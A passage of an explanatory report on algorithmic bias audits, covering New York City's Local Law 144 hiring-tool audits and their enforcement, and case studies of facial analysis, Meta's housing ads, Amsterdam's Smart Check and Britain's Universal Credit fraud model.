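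Wright and colleagues propose defining the covered software by its function, so that any tool that ranks applicants would need an audit, however much weight the employer gives it. This would remove much of the uncertainty, because an inspector would only have to establish that an employer uses such a tool. At present, the inspector also has to find out how recruiters combine the tool's score with everything else they know about an applicant.

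### Why the published audits are a biased sample

An employer that gets a bad audit result has good reason to keep it private. Publishing it could help a rejected applicant sue, and a discrimination case can cost far more than the penalty for not publishing, which is at most $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish the results. Auditors also said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market violate the four-fifths rule.

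Selective publication can make published audit results look much better than the full set. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and 40 of them get a ratio below 0.8. If 50 of the 60 employers with good results publish them, but only 10 of the 40 with bad results do, 17% of the published audits show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all audits.

The search results fit this pattern but don't prove it. Wright and colleagues collected 13 different audit reports containing 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. They also knew of an employer that had taken down a report with two low ratios before their study began. The employer didn't reply when they asked why, and it may have stopped using the tool.

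Auditors can also affect the results. One told Groves and colleagues that the guidance on choosing data was so loose that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick records that gave "stellar results". Others described vendors who withheld data or relied on nondisclosure agreements. One client had no data on applicants' sex and assumed half were men and half women, because that is roughly the national split. Some auditors guessed race or sex from names, which the law doesn't allow.

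Groves and colleagues also found little agreement about what makes an auditor independent. Some interviewees thought an auditor could advise a client on how to improve a tool, while others thought this would compromise the audit. Another department of the employer carried out some early audits. Advice on improving a tool is useful because the law doesn't require employers to fix anything, but an auditor who helped redesign a tool has a reason to approve it the following year.

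### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues made the largest collection of these audits. A team of six spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors, and found 44 reports published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The reports contained 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law's definition, so the companies that published no audit didn't necessarily break the law.

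More than half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so employers do publish some unflattering figures. In the earlier study, only nine of 386 ratios (2.3%) were low, but a full audit can contain 23 ratios. If low ratios occurred at random at that rate, about 41% of audits of that size would have at least one. All of the low ratios involved race or combinations of race and sex, rather than sex alone. Some of the groups in these comparisons are small, so chance has more influence.

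The reports had many other problems:

- **Invented data.** The law lets auditors use "test data" when an employer has too few real applicants, and 16% of reports did so. One audit used scores from a random number generator. Such an audit would show ratios close to 1 even if the real tool rejected every woman.
- **Other employers' data.** Because the law allows pooling, readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. Reports on HireVue tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some of the same results.
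- **Impossible ratios.** In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, because auditors had not used the most-selected group for comparison.
- **Missing details.** The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of audits, or the date when the employer began using the tool in 86%.
- **Vanishing records.** Some employers replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. The researchers found a 2024 report to match only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023.

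Some companies still presented their audits as proof of fairness. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group.

### Recalculating a ratio with the missing people

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. Auditors leave these people out of the ratios, so Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much they could change the results. If a tool assessed some people of unknown race, the selection rate for any one group must lie between two limits:

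lowest rate = known people selected ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

highest rate = (known people selected + unknown applicants) ÷ (known applicants + unknown applicants)

In another example from the city's rules, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (51.7%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6%), so the ratio for Black applicants is 0.84. The tool also assesses 250 people whose sex or race is unknown. The table keeps the white selection rate fixed, as the researchers' method does.

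| Assumption about the 250 people | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the audit does | 170 ÷ 390 = 43.6% | 0.84 |
| All are Black and the tool rejected them all | 170 ÷ 640 = 26.6% | 0.51 |
| 38 are Black, the same share as among known applicants, and the tool rejected all 38 | 170 ÷ 428 = 39.7% | 0.77 |

Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8 under the assumption in the second row. The figure falls to 28% if applicants whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as the other applicants, as in the third row.

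Both figures describe unlikely worst cases. If 38 of the applicants of unknown race are Black, the tool would fail the four-fifths rule only if it selected six or fewer of them. At the selection rate for known Black applicants, it would select about 17. People who decline to state their race may be selected at a different rate from those who state it, but probably not often by that much. Still, the recalculation shows that a published ratio of 0.84 is not enough to establish that the tool passed.

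Auditors could narrow the range by reporting how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, a number they should already have. If it selected 120 of the 250, at most 130 of them could be rejected Black applicants, and the lowest possible ratio would rise from 0.51 to 0.63. The law doesn't require auditors to report this number, but Gerchick and colleagues recommend it.

Missing demographic data was still a problem in a more recent analysis, *Towards Using AI Bias Audits As Inputs For Red Teaming and Performance* (Ogbanufe, 2026). The missing share ranged from under 3% in some audits to over 50% in others, compared with about 9% in the city's example. When it is over 50%, the ratios describe fewer than half of the people the tool assessed. Ogbanufe suggests using the gaps in an audit to decide where to test a tool harder.

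### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review calling DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective". DCWP had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they examined the same companies. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and publication. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which conducts such audits itself.

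All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison shows how carefully DCWP read audits, but not how many employers wrongly failed to publish one. DLA Piper reports that DCWP didn't follow its own enforcement workbook or consult the experts available to it at the city's technology office when deciding whether a company had broken the law.

DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few. The Comptroller's staff tested the process by calling 311, the city's public hotline, about hiring tools. DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

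DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants rarely know how much weight an employer gives a tool, and most people who tried to complain through the hotline would have failed to reach the right agency.

### The case for the law

Before Local Law 144, outsiders could rarely see how a hiring tool's results differed between groups. The law created a public record, and researchers found most of the faults described above only because they could read the audits. In late 2024, Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Bias Laws Limited by Lack of Transparency in Tools* reported that New York City appeared to be the only place in the United States that required employers to post such audits.

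The law also created work for auditors. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 auditing organisations in their collection. Some auditors told Groves and colleagues that the requirement let them raise wider questions with clients, such as who in the company should have a say in how it uses AI. One auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which always comes out badly but makes the later ones better.

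This is a reasonable defence of passing the law in 2021, but a weaker defence of leaving it unchanged. Its main faults have fairly simple remedies. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a tool, that the agency keep all audits in one public place, and that old audits stay available. The city could make these changes without deciding which ratio is fair. They would cost employers and the agency some money, and more employers might stop using covered tools in the city. That would help applicants only if whatever replaced the tools was less biased.

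### What the city has changed

DCWP agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Timko and Schmidt report that DCWP promised to track complaints properly, train its staff, consult the technology office and check whether employers renew their audits each year. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate all the potential problems the Comptroller's staff had found.

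The agency has since gained a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that his first ten months brought a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Many of the agency's recent initiatives concern prices and subscriptions, but the law firm also advises companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. In October 2026, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* described the city's AI strategy as emphasising enforcing existing laws.

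New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect the city's own employees, including in hiring, but doesn't change the audit rules for private employers.

More staff could make a real difference to null compliance. DCWP's commissioner can issue subpoenas, so the agency could find out how much weight an employer gives a tool, which the students searching websites could not. It would have to start investigations itself, because the applicants who might complain don't have that information either.

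## Do audits and assessments reduce discrimination?

Bias audits and impact assessments have reduced discrimination in some cases, but nobody has shown that requiring them does so in general. No one appears to have published a randomised study of a law requiring them, or a quasi-experimental study comparing similar organisations that were and were not subject to such a law. The evidence comes from individual cases, and the most informative concern facial-analysis software, Facebook's housing ads and two systems for checking welfare applications.

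### What would count as evidence

A convincing study would show that people's outcomes improved more than they would have without the audits, and that the improvement lasted. Suppose a city starts requiring audits, and over two years the average impact ratio for women rises from 0.75 to 0.85. In a similar city with no such law, it rises from 0.74 to 0.81. The law's estimated effect is 0.10 − 0.07 = 0.03, much less than the first city's total increase. A legislature could make such a comparison more reliable by requiring a randomly chosen half of employers to comply a year before the rest.

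An audit helps people only if someone tests the system, the test finds the problem, the organisation changes something, and the change works. Suppose half of all biased systems are tested, 60% of those tests find the bias, organisations act on half of the findings, and half of the repairs succeed. Audits would then fix 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 7.5% of biased systems. These rates are invented, but there are real cases of failure at each of these stages.

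Organizations often don't test their algorithms for bias. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city of Rotterdam had never checked whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and the French social security agency CNAF had never audited its model for bias. Most New York employers published no audit results, and Canada's assessments can record a difference between groups without measuring it. pymetrics tested and adjusted its models, yet some still showed adverse impact among real applicants. Obermeyer and colleagues improved the hospital algorithm's scores but had no data on whether patients' care improved.

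### Gender Shades and the companies it named

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that predicts a person's sex from a photograph. The software came from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the maker of Face++. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, and compared the results by sex and skin tone. They sent their findings to all three companies.

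Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each product got the sex of darker-skinned women wrong.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate in the first audit | Error rate in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
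| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos are a poor control group because nobody tested them in the first round, so we don't know whether they were also improving. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random. Microsoft told Buolamwini that it had already taken steps to improve its accuracy, according to Business Standard (2018), so some of the improvement might have come without the audit.

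Amazon's later results are further evidence that audits can reduce these gaps. The follow-up study named Amazon publicly in January 2019, and Amazon then released an updated product. When *Saving Face* (2020) tested the same task on photographs of celebrities, the gap in error rates between lighter-skinned men and darker-skinned women was 0.5 percentage points for Amazon and 0.25 for Microsoft. It was 19.1 points for Clarifai, which the earlier audits had not covered. Because the gaps were small for companies named in two separate rounds of audits but large for a company that had not been named, the audits probably did cause much of the improvement.

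The improvement was narrow, though. *Saving Face* found large disparities in the same companies' products on other tasks, and suggests that public audits may lead companies to improve only on the tasks auditors test. The companies' announcements also didn't reliably show how much had changed. IBM promised a nearly tenfold increase in accuracy for darker-skinned women, but in Raji and Buolamwini's test its error rate only halved.

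None of these tests followed the people whose faces companies and police forces were analysing. IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial analysis in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire the feature that guesses a person's sex. But police forces mostly use facial recognition to match a face against a database, and guessing a person's sex correctly doesn't prevent false matches. When the US government's standards institute tested matching software in 2019, many of the programs produced false matches for Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as for white faces.

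### Facebook's housing ads

In 2022 Meta settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in the delivery of housing ads on its platforms. It agreed to bring the audience that sees each ad closer to the audience that the advertiser selected. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how the settlement measures the difference, which it calls variance:

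variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |group's share of the eligible audience − group's share of the ad's views|

The eligible shares are based on how many ads of any kind each group saw in the past 30 days. If men and women each account for half of those views, but men get 40% of a particular ad's views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. While an ad runs, Meta's system measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids to reduce it. Meta knows users' sex from their profiles but has to estimate their race from surnames and postcodes.

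The settlement sets the share of housing ads that must stay within each limit.

| Limit on variance | Ads with at least 300 views | Ads with at least 1,000 views |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 91.7% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Every four months, the outside consultancy Guidehouse reviews whether Meta has met these targets. Meta proposed Guidehouse and pays it, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculates the variance from totals that Meta supplies, so it can confirm that Meta's arithmetic is right. But it has little means of checking the totals themselves, because it runs no ads of its own and can't inspect Meta's internal data.

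Imana and colleagues therefore bought ads themselves. They ran each ad twice, on separate but similar audiences, and labelled one copy as a housing ad to switch the system on. They used ads for other things, such as a hair product and a golf course, because Meta may reject an unlabelled housing ad. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it. In the 18 pairs that tested sex, it was usually below 5% even without the system.

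These figures make the system look somewhat better than it is. The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with the system on, and those ads were bound to be close to their own average. But the raw audiences also changed a lot. Black users received 60–65% of the hair-product ad's views without the system and 43–44% with it.

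With the system on, delivery was more equal, but ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average and cost advertisers 12% more per thousand people reached. In four of six comparisons using the hair-product ad, the system narrowed the gap while showing the ad less to both groups. When the researchers instead divided an ad's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's method, so the extra cost resulted from how Meta chose to comply.

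A company can also meet the targets while helping very few people. If a hundred men each see an ad once and one woman sees it a hundred times, the ad has the same number of views from each sex. Each ad also counts equally toward the targets, however many views it gets. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the most-viewed 19% received 79% of all views, so a company allowed to miss the target for 19% of ads could miss it for the ads that account for most views. The researchers have no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse doesn't check for it.

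Meta voluntarily extended the system to ads for jobs and credit, where the settlement sets no targets. When the researchers labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55–60% of its views, and the variance stayed above 10%. The ad's audience changed far more when it was labelled as a housing ad, the category where Meta had binding targets. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but the comparison is unusually clean because the company, the ad and the stated purpose of the system were the same. Nobody has measured whether the change in audience helped anyone find a home.

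### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam did most of what experts recommend before it let an algorithm help decide which welfare applicants to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of its investigations, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than its caseworkers. It chose a type of model that people can inspect, left out sex, nationality and ethnic background, and listed the model in its register of algorithms. It also consulted its Participation Council, an advisory body that includes people on welfare, and the council opposed the project.

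The model, called Smart Check, used 15 facts about an applicant to produce a risk score and referred anyone who scored above 0.56 to an investigator. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon people to meetings and visit their homes. The city trained the model on past investigations, so the labels recorded caseworkers' judgments, which the city admitted were partly subjective. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

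The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the flagged cases, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports obtained the code through a public records request and had the city run further tests on its data. It gives these results for the first model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
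| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags against them were more often wrong. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

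The developers then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had merited investigation, they gave less weight to people with a non-Western nationality and more to people with a Western one. They did the reverse among the other cases. On the same test applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. The developers did not try to correct any other disparity, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

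From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on every new application. The model now wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased, while the chance that one would find something hardly changed. In late November, the city announced it was dropping the project.

Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low, which is consistent with the difference between the training data and ordinary applications. A higher threshold could have prevented them. The reversal by nationality is harder to explain, and chance may have contributed. Because the model completely replaced the caseworkers in the pilot, the city couldn't check whether they would also have flagged too many women that summer. It could have done so by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

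The pilot succeeded as a test because it found a problem that earlier checks had missed, and the city acted on it within months. But those earlier checks had made the model look ready, and as a result real applicants faced investigations. It is also unclear how much the bias findings contributed to the city's decision to drop the model. The model was barely better than caseworkers at finding problem cases, so the city would have had good reason to drop it even if it had treated every group alike.

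### Britain's Universal Credit model

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Since 2021 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has used a model to flag requests that may be fraudulent. A member of staff reviews each flagged request and decides whether to pay.

In its first analysis of its fraud detection model, in February 2024, the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found statistically significant disparities for all four characteristics it examined: age, disability, marital status and nationality. It nevertheless reported "no immediate concerns" of unfair treatment, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The public saw a redacted copy of the analysis only because the charity Public Law Project made a freedom of information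 request. DWP agreed to publish its analysis after Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that it had not done enough to understand the effects of machine learning, according to the Public Law Project.

The published version, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares how likely the model was to refer different groups' requests to staff and how likely those referrals were to be correct, meaning that staff then refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as likely as the comparison group.

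| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 (not significant) |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

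DWP counts a result as good if both figures move in the same direction. It therefore accepts the results for couples and for people with an illness, and says the model is not working as well as expected for older people and non-UK nationals.

This standard is odd because DWP can count a result as good even when the model wrongly refers more couples than single claimants. Suppose the model refers 10 of every 1,000 single claimants and is right about 4 of them. By DWP's ratios, it would refer about 8.3 of every 1,000 couples and be right about only 0.8. It would then wrongly refer 7.5 couples per 1,000, compared with 6 single claimants. The result for non-UK nationals, which DWP considers inconsistent, is close to the predictive parity that Northpointe cited in defence of COMPAS. That doesn't show the model is fair, since a referral counts as "correct" when staff refuse the money, and they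 may be quicker to refuse non-UK nationals.

DWP concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and that it could keep using the model, though it would retrain it. Its best argument is that a wrong referral does little harm. Staff don't know whether the model picked a case, because DWP mixes in randomly chosen requests, and people whose requests were approved waited a median of one day longer. A delay of that length is much milder than a home visit. But the median leaves out people whose honest requests were refused, and a day's delay matters more to someone who has no money for food.

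Age was the only characteristic protected by the Equality Act that the analysis could measure, so it doesn't cover race or sex. DWP uses its equality questionnaire only when at least 70% of the relevant people have answered it, and too few of the people the model referred had done so. Amnesty International complained that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination" (quoted in Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). DWP could reduce this problem by surveying a random sample of the people it refers.

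Trendall reported in April 2026 that the model was still in use. In three years it had saved less than £5 million, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026), dated 10 July, is about an assessment of the model's effectiveness, in which DWP was to give details of the retraining. In October an MP asked how often AI models had referred claims for investigation, and what the rates were by protected characteristic. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the government's answer that DWP does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". The answer gave no rates, and its wording does not cover the advances model, which refers requests for a check before payment. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports that DWP is now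 testing another model to choose Universal Credit claims for review.

### Compared with what?

If an organisation withdraws a biased system, people usually make the decisions instead. The résumé experiments show that people discriminate too, so a system with a disparity can still be an improvement over human decisions.

Amsterdam is one of the few places that measured bias in both its caseworkers' decisions and its model, Smart Check. The caseworkers wrongly investigated women more often than men and were, if anything, less likely to wrongly investigate people with a foreign nationality. The first version of Smart Check introduced a bias against foreigners that the caseworkers did not have. When the city dropped the model, it returned to a process that it knew was biased against women.

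Other comparisons favour the algorithm. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used New York City records to compare judges' bail decisions with a model's predictions. It estimated that a court following the model could jail up to 42% fewer people without any increase in crime, and could also reduce racial disparities. The estimate comes from a simulation that assumed judges would follow the model's recommendations.

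Judges often don't follow recommendations based on risk scores. In 2011, Kentucky began to recommend release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate scores. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright found that judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants with moderate scores than for similar white defendants. An auditor who tested only the scores would have missed this disparity, which arose from how judges used them. DWP calls human review its "ultimate safeguard", but the protection it gives depends on what the reviewers do, and the hospital's doctors corrected very little.

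The alternative to an algorithm may also be a rule that treats everyone alike. Before DWP introduced its model and other automated checks, it made every claimant attend an interview before paying an advance, according to the model's entry in the government's transparency register, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. That included people who were ill or had small children. With 1.4 million advances a year, the model probably spares far more honest claimants a check than it wrongly refers for one, although the people it refers are disproportionately older or foreign.

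DWP already has the data for a better comparison. Staff review a random sample of requests alongside the ones the model refers, without knowing which are which. The refusal rates in that sample would show whether staff find more fraud among non-UK nationals when the model doesn't choose the cases. DWP's published assessment uses the sample only to show that the model is about three times as good as random selection at finding fraud.

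### Why some audits led to change

| System | Could outsiders test it? | Did a binding target apply? | Was a repair available? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial analysis | Yes | No | Yes, and it improved the product | Errors fell on the tested task |
| Meta's housing ads | Yes, by buying ads | Yes | Yes, at a cost to advertisers | Audiences became more even |
| Meta's job and credit ads | Yes, by buying ads | No | The same one | Little change in a small test |
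| Smart Check | Only with the city's help | No | The city tried one, and it failed | The city dropped the project |
| Universal Credit advances | No | No | DWP promised to retrain the model | DWP kept using it |

Bad publicity seems to work best when a company has competitors and fixing the bias also improves its product. A facial-analysis program that recognises more women correctly, for example, is easier to sell. DWP has no competitors, and although years of criticism from campaigners got the analysis of its model published, DWP could still decide how to interpret the figures.

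The evidence for binding targets is stronger because of the difference between Meta's housing ads and its other ads. Binding targets also encourage a company to meet them in whatever way suits it, as the higher costs and smaller audiences suggest. Meta has a further reason to keep the job-ad system weak if a stronger one would drive advertisers away.

Amsterdam is the exception because it stopped without being forced to. It had written down its goals before the pilot, including avoiding bias, and the results clearly missed them. DWP, by contrast, can still judge a disparity "reasonable" after seeing it. An organisation that decides in advance which result would make it stop will find it harder to explain that result away. One city is weak evidence for this, but deciding in advance takes almost no effort.

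These cases can't show how often audits succeed. We know about them because a researcher, a journalist or a court got involved. When a company tests its model internally and doesn't disclose the result, there is no public record of whether it fixed the model or ignored the problem.

### Can an audit do harm?

Critics argue that a weak audit is worse than none, because it makes a system look legitimate and discourages people from challenging it. For example, HireVue misrepresented a narrow review of its documents in a press release, and a vendor in New York cited its audit as proof that its tool was free of bias. The City of Amsterdam's public register listed equal treatment as an advantage of the Smart Check pilot, based on a bias analysis that the pilot's results later contradicted.

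Official watchdogs can be reassured too. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, looked into claims that DWP's model discriminated by nationality. It closed the case in August 2026. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) explains that DWP had shown the IMA that "nationality, or similar, is not a risk factor in the model". It also mentions DWP's fairness assessment and transparency register entry.

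But other inputs can still act as proxies for nationality, and according to the fairness assessment, the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often as UK nationals. Most details about the model's data are withheld from the register entry. The IMA also saw classified information, and DWP's published figures don't separate European citizens from other non-UK nationals, so the IMA's conclusion may be right. But the reasons it gives in public don't support it.

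The counterargument is that organisations call their systems fair whether or not anyone has tested them, and a published test at least gives critics evidence to examine. Amnesty and the Public Law Project based much of their criticism on DWP's own analysis. Anyone can read the tables in that analysis and reject its conclusion about couples, which they couldn't do if DWP had published only the words "minimal concerns". HireVue's audit was harder to dispute because it was confidential.

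An audit is most likely to give false reassurance when the organisation publishes a verdict without the figures, or doesn't say which groups were left out. The size of this effect is unknown, but researchers could measure it by telling some rejected applicants that the tool had passed an audit, telling others nothing, and comparing how many challenge the decision.
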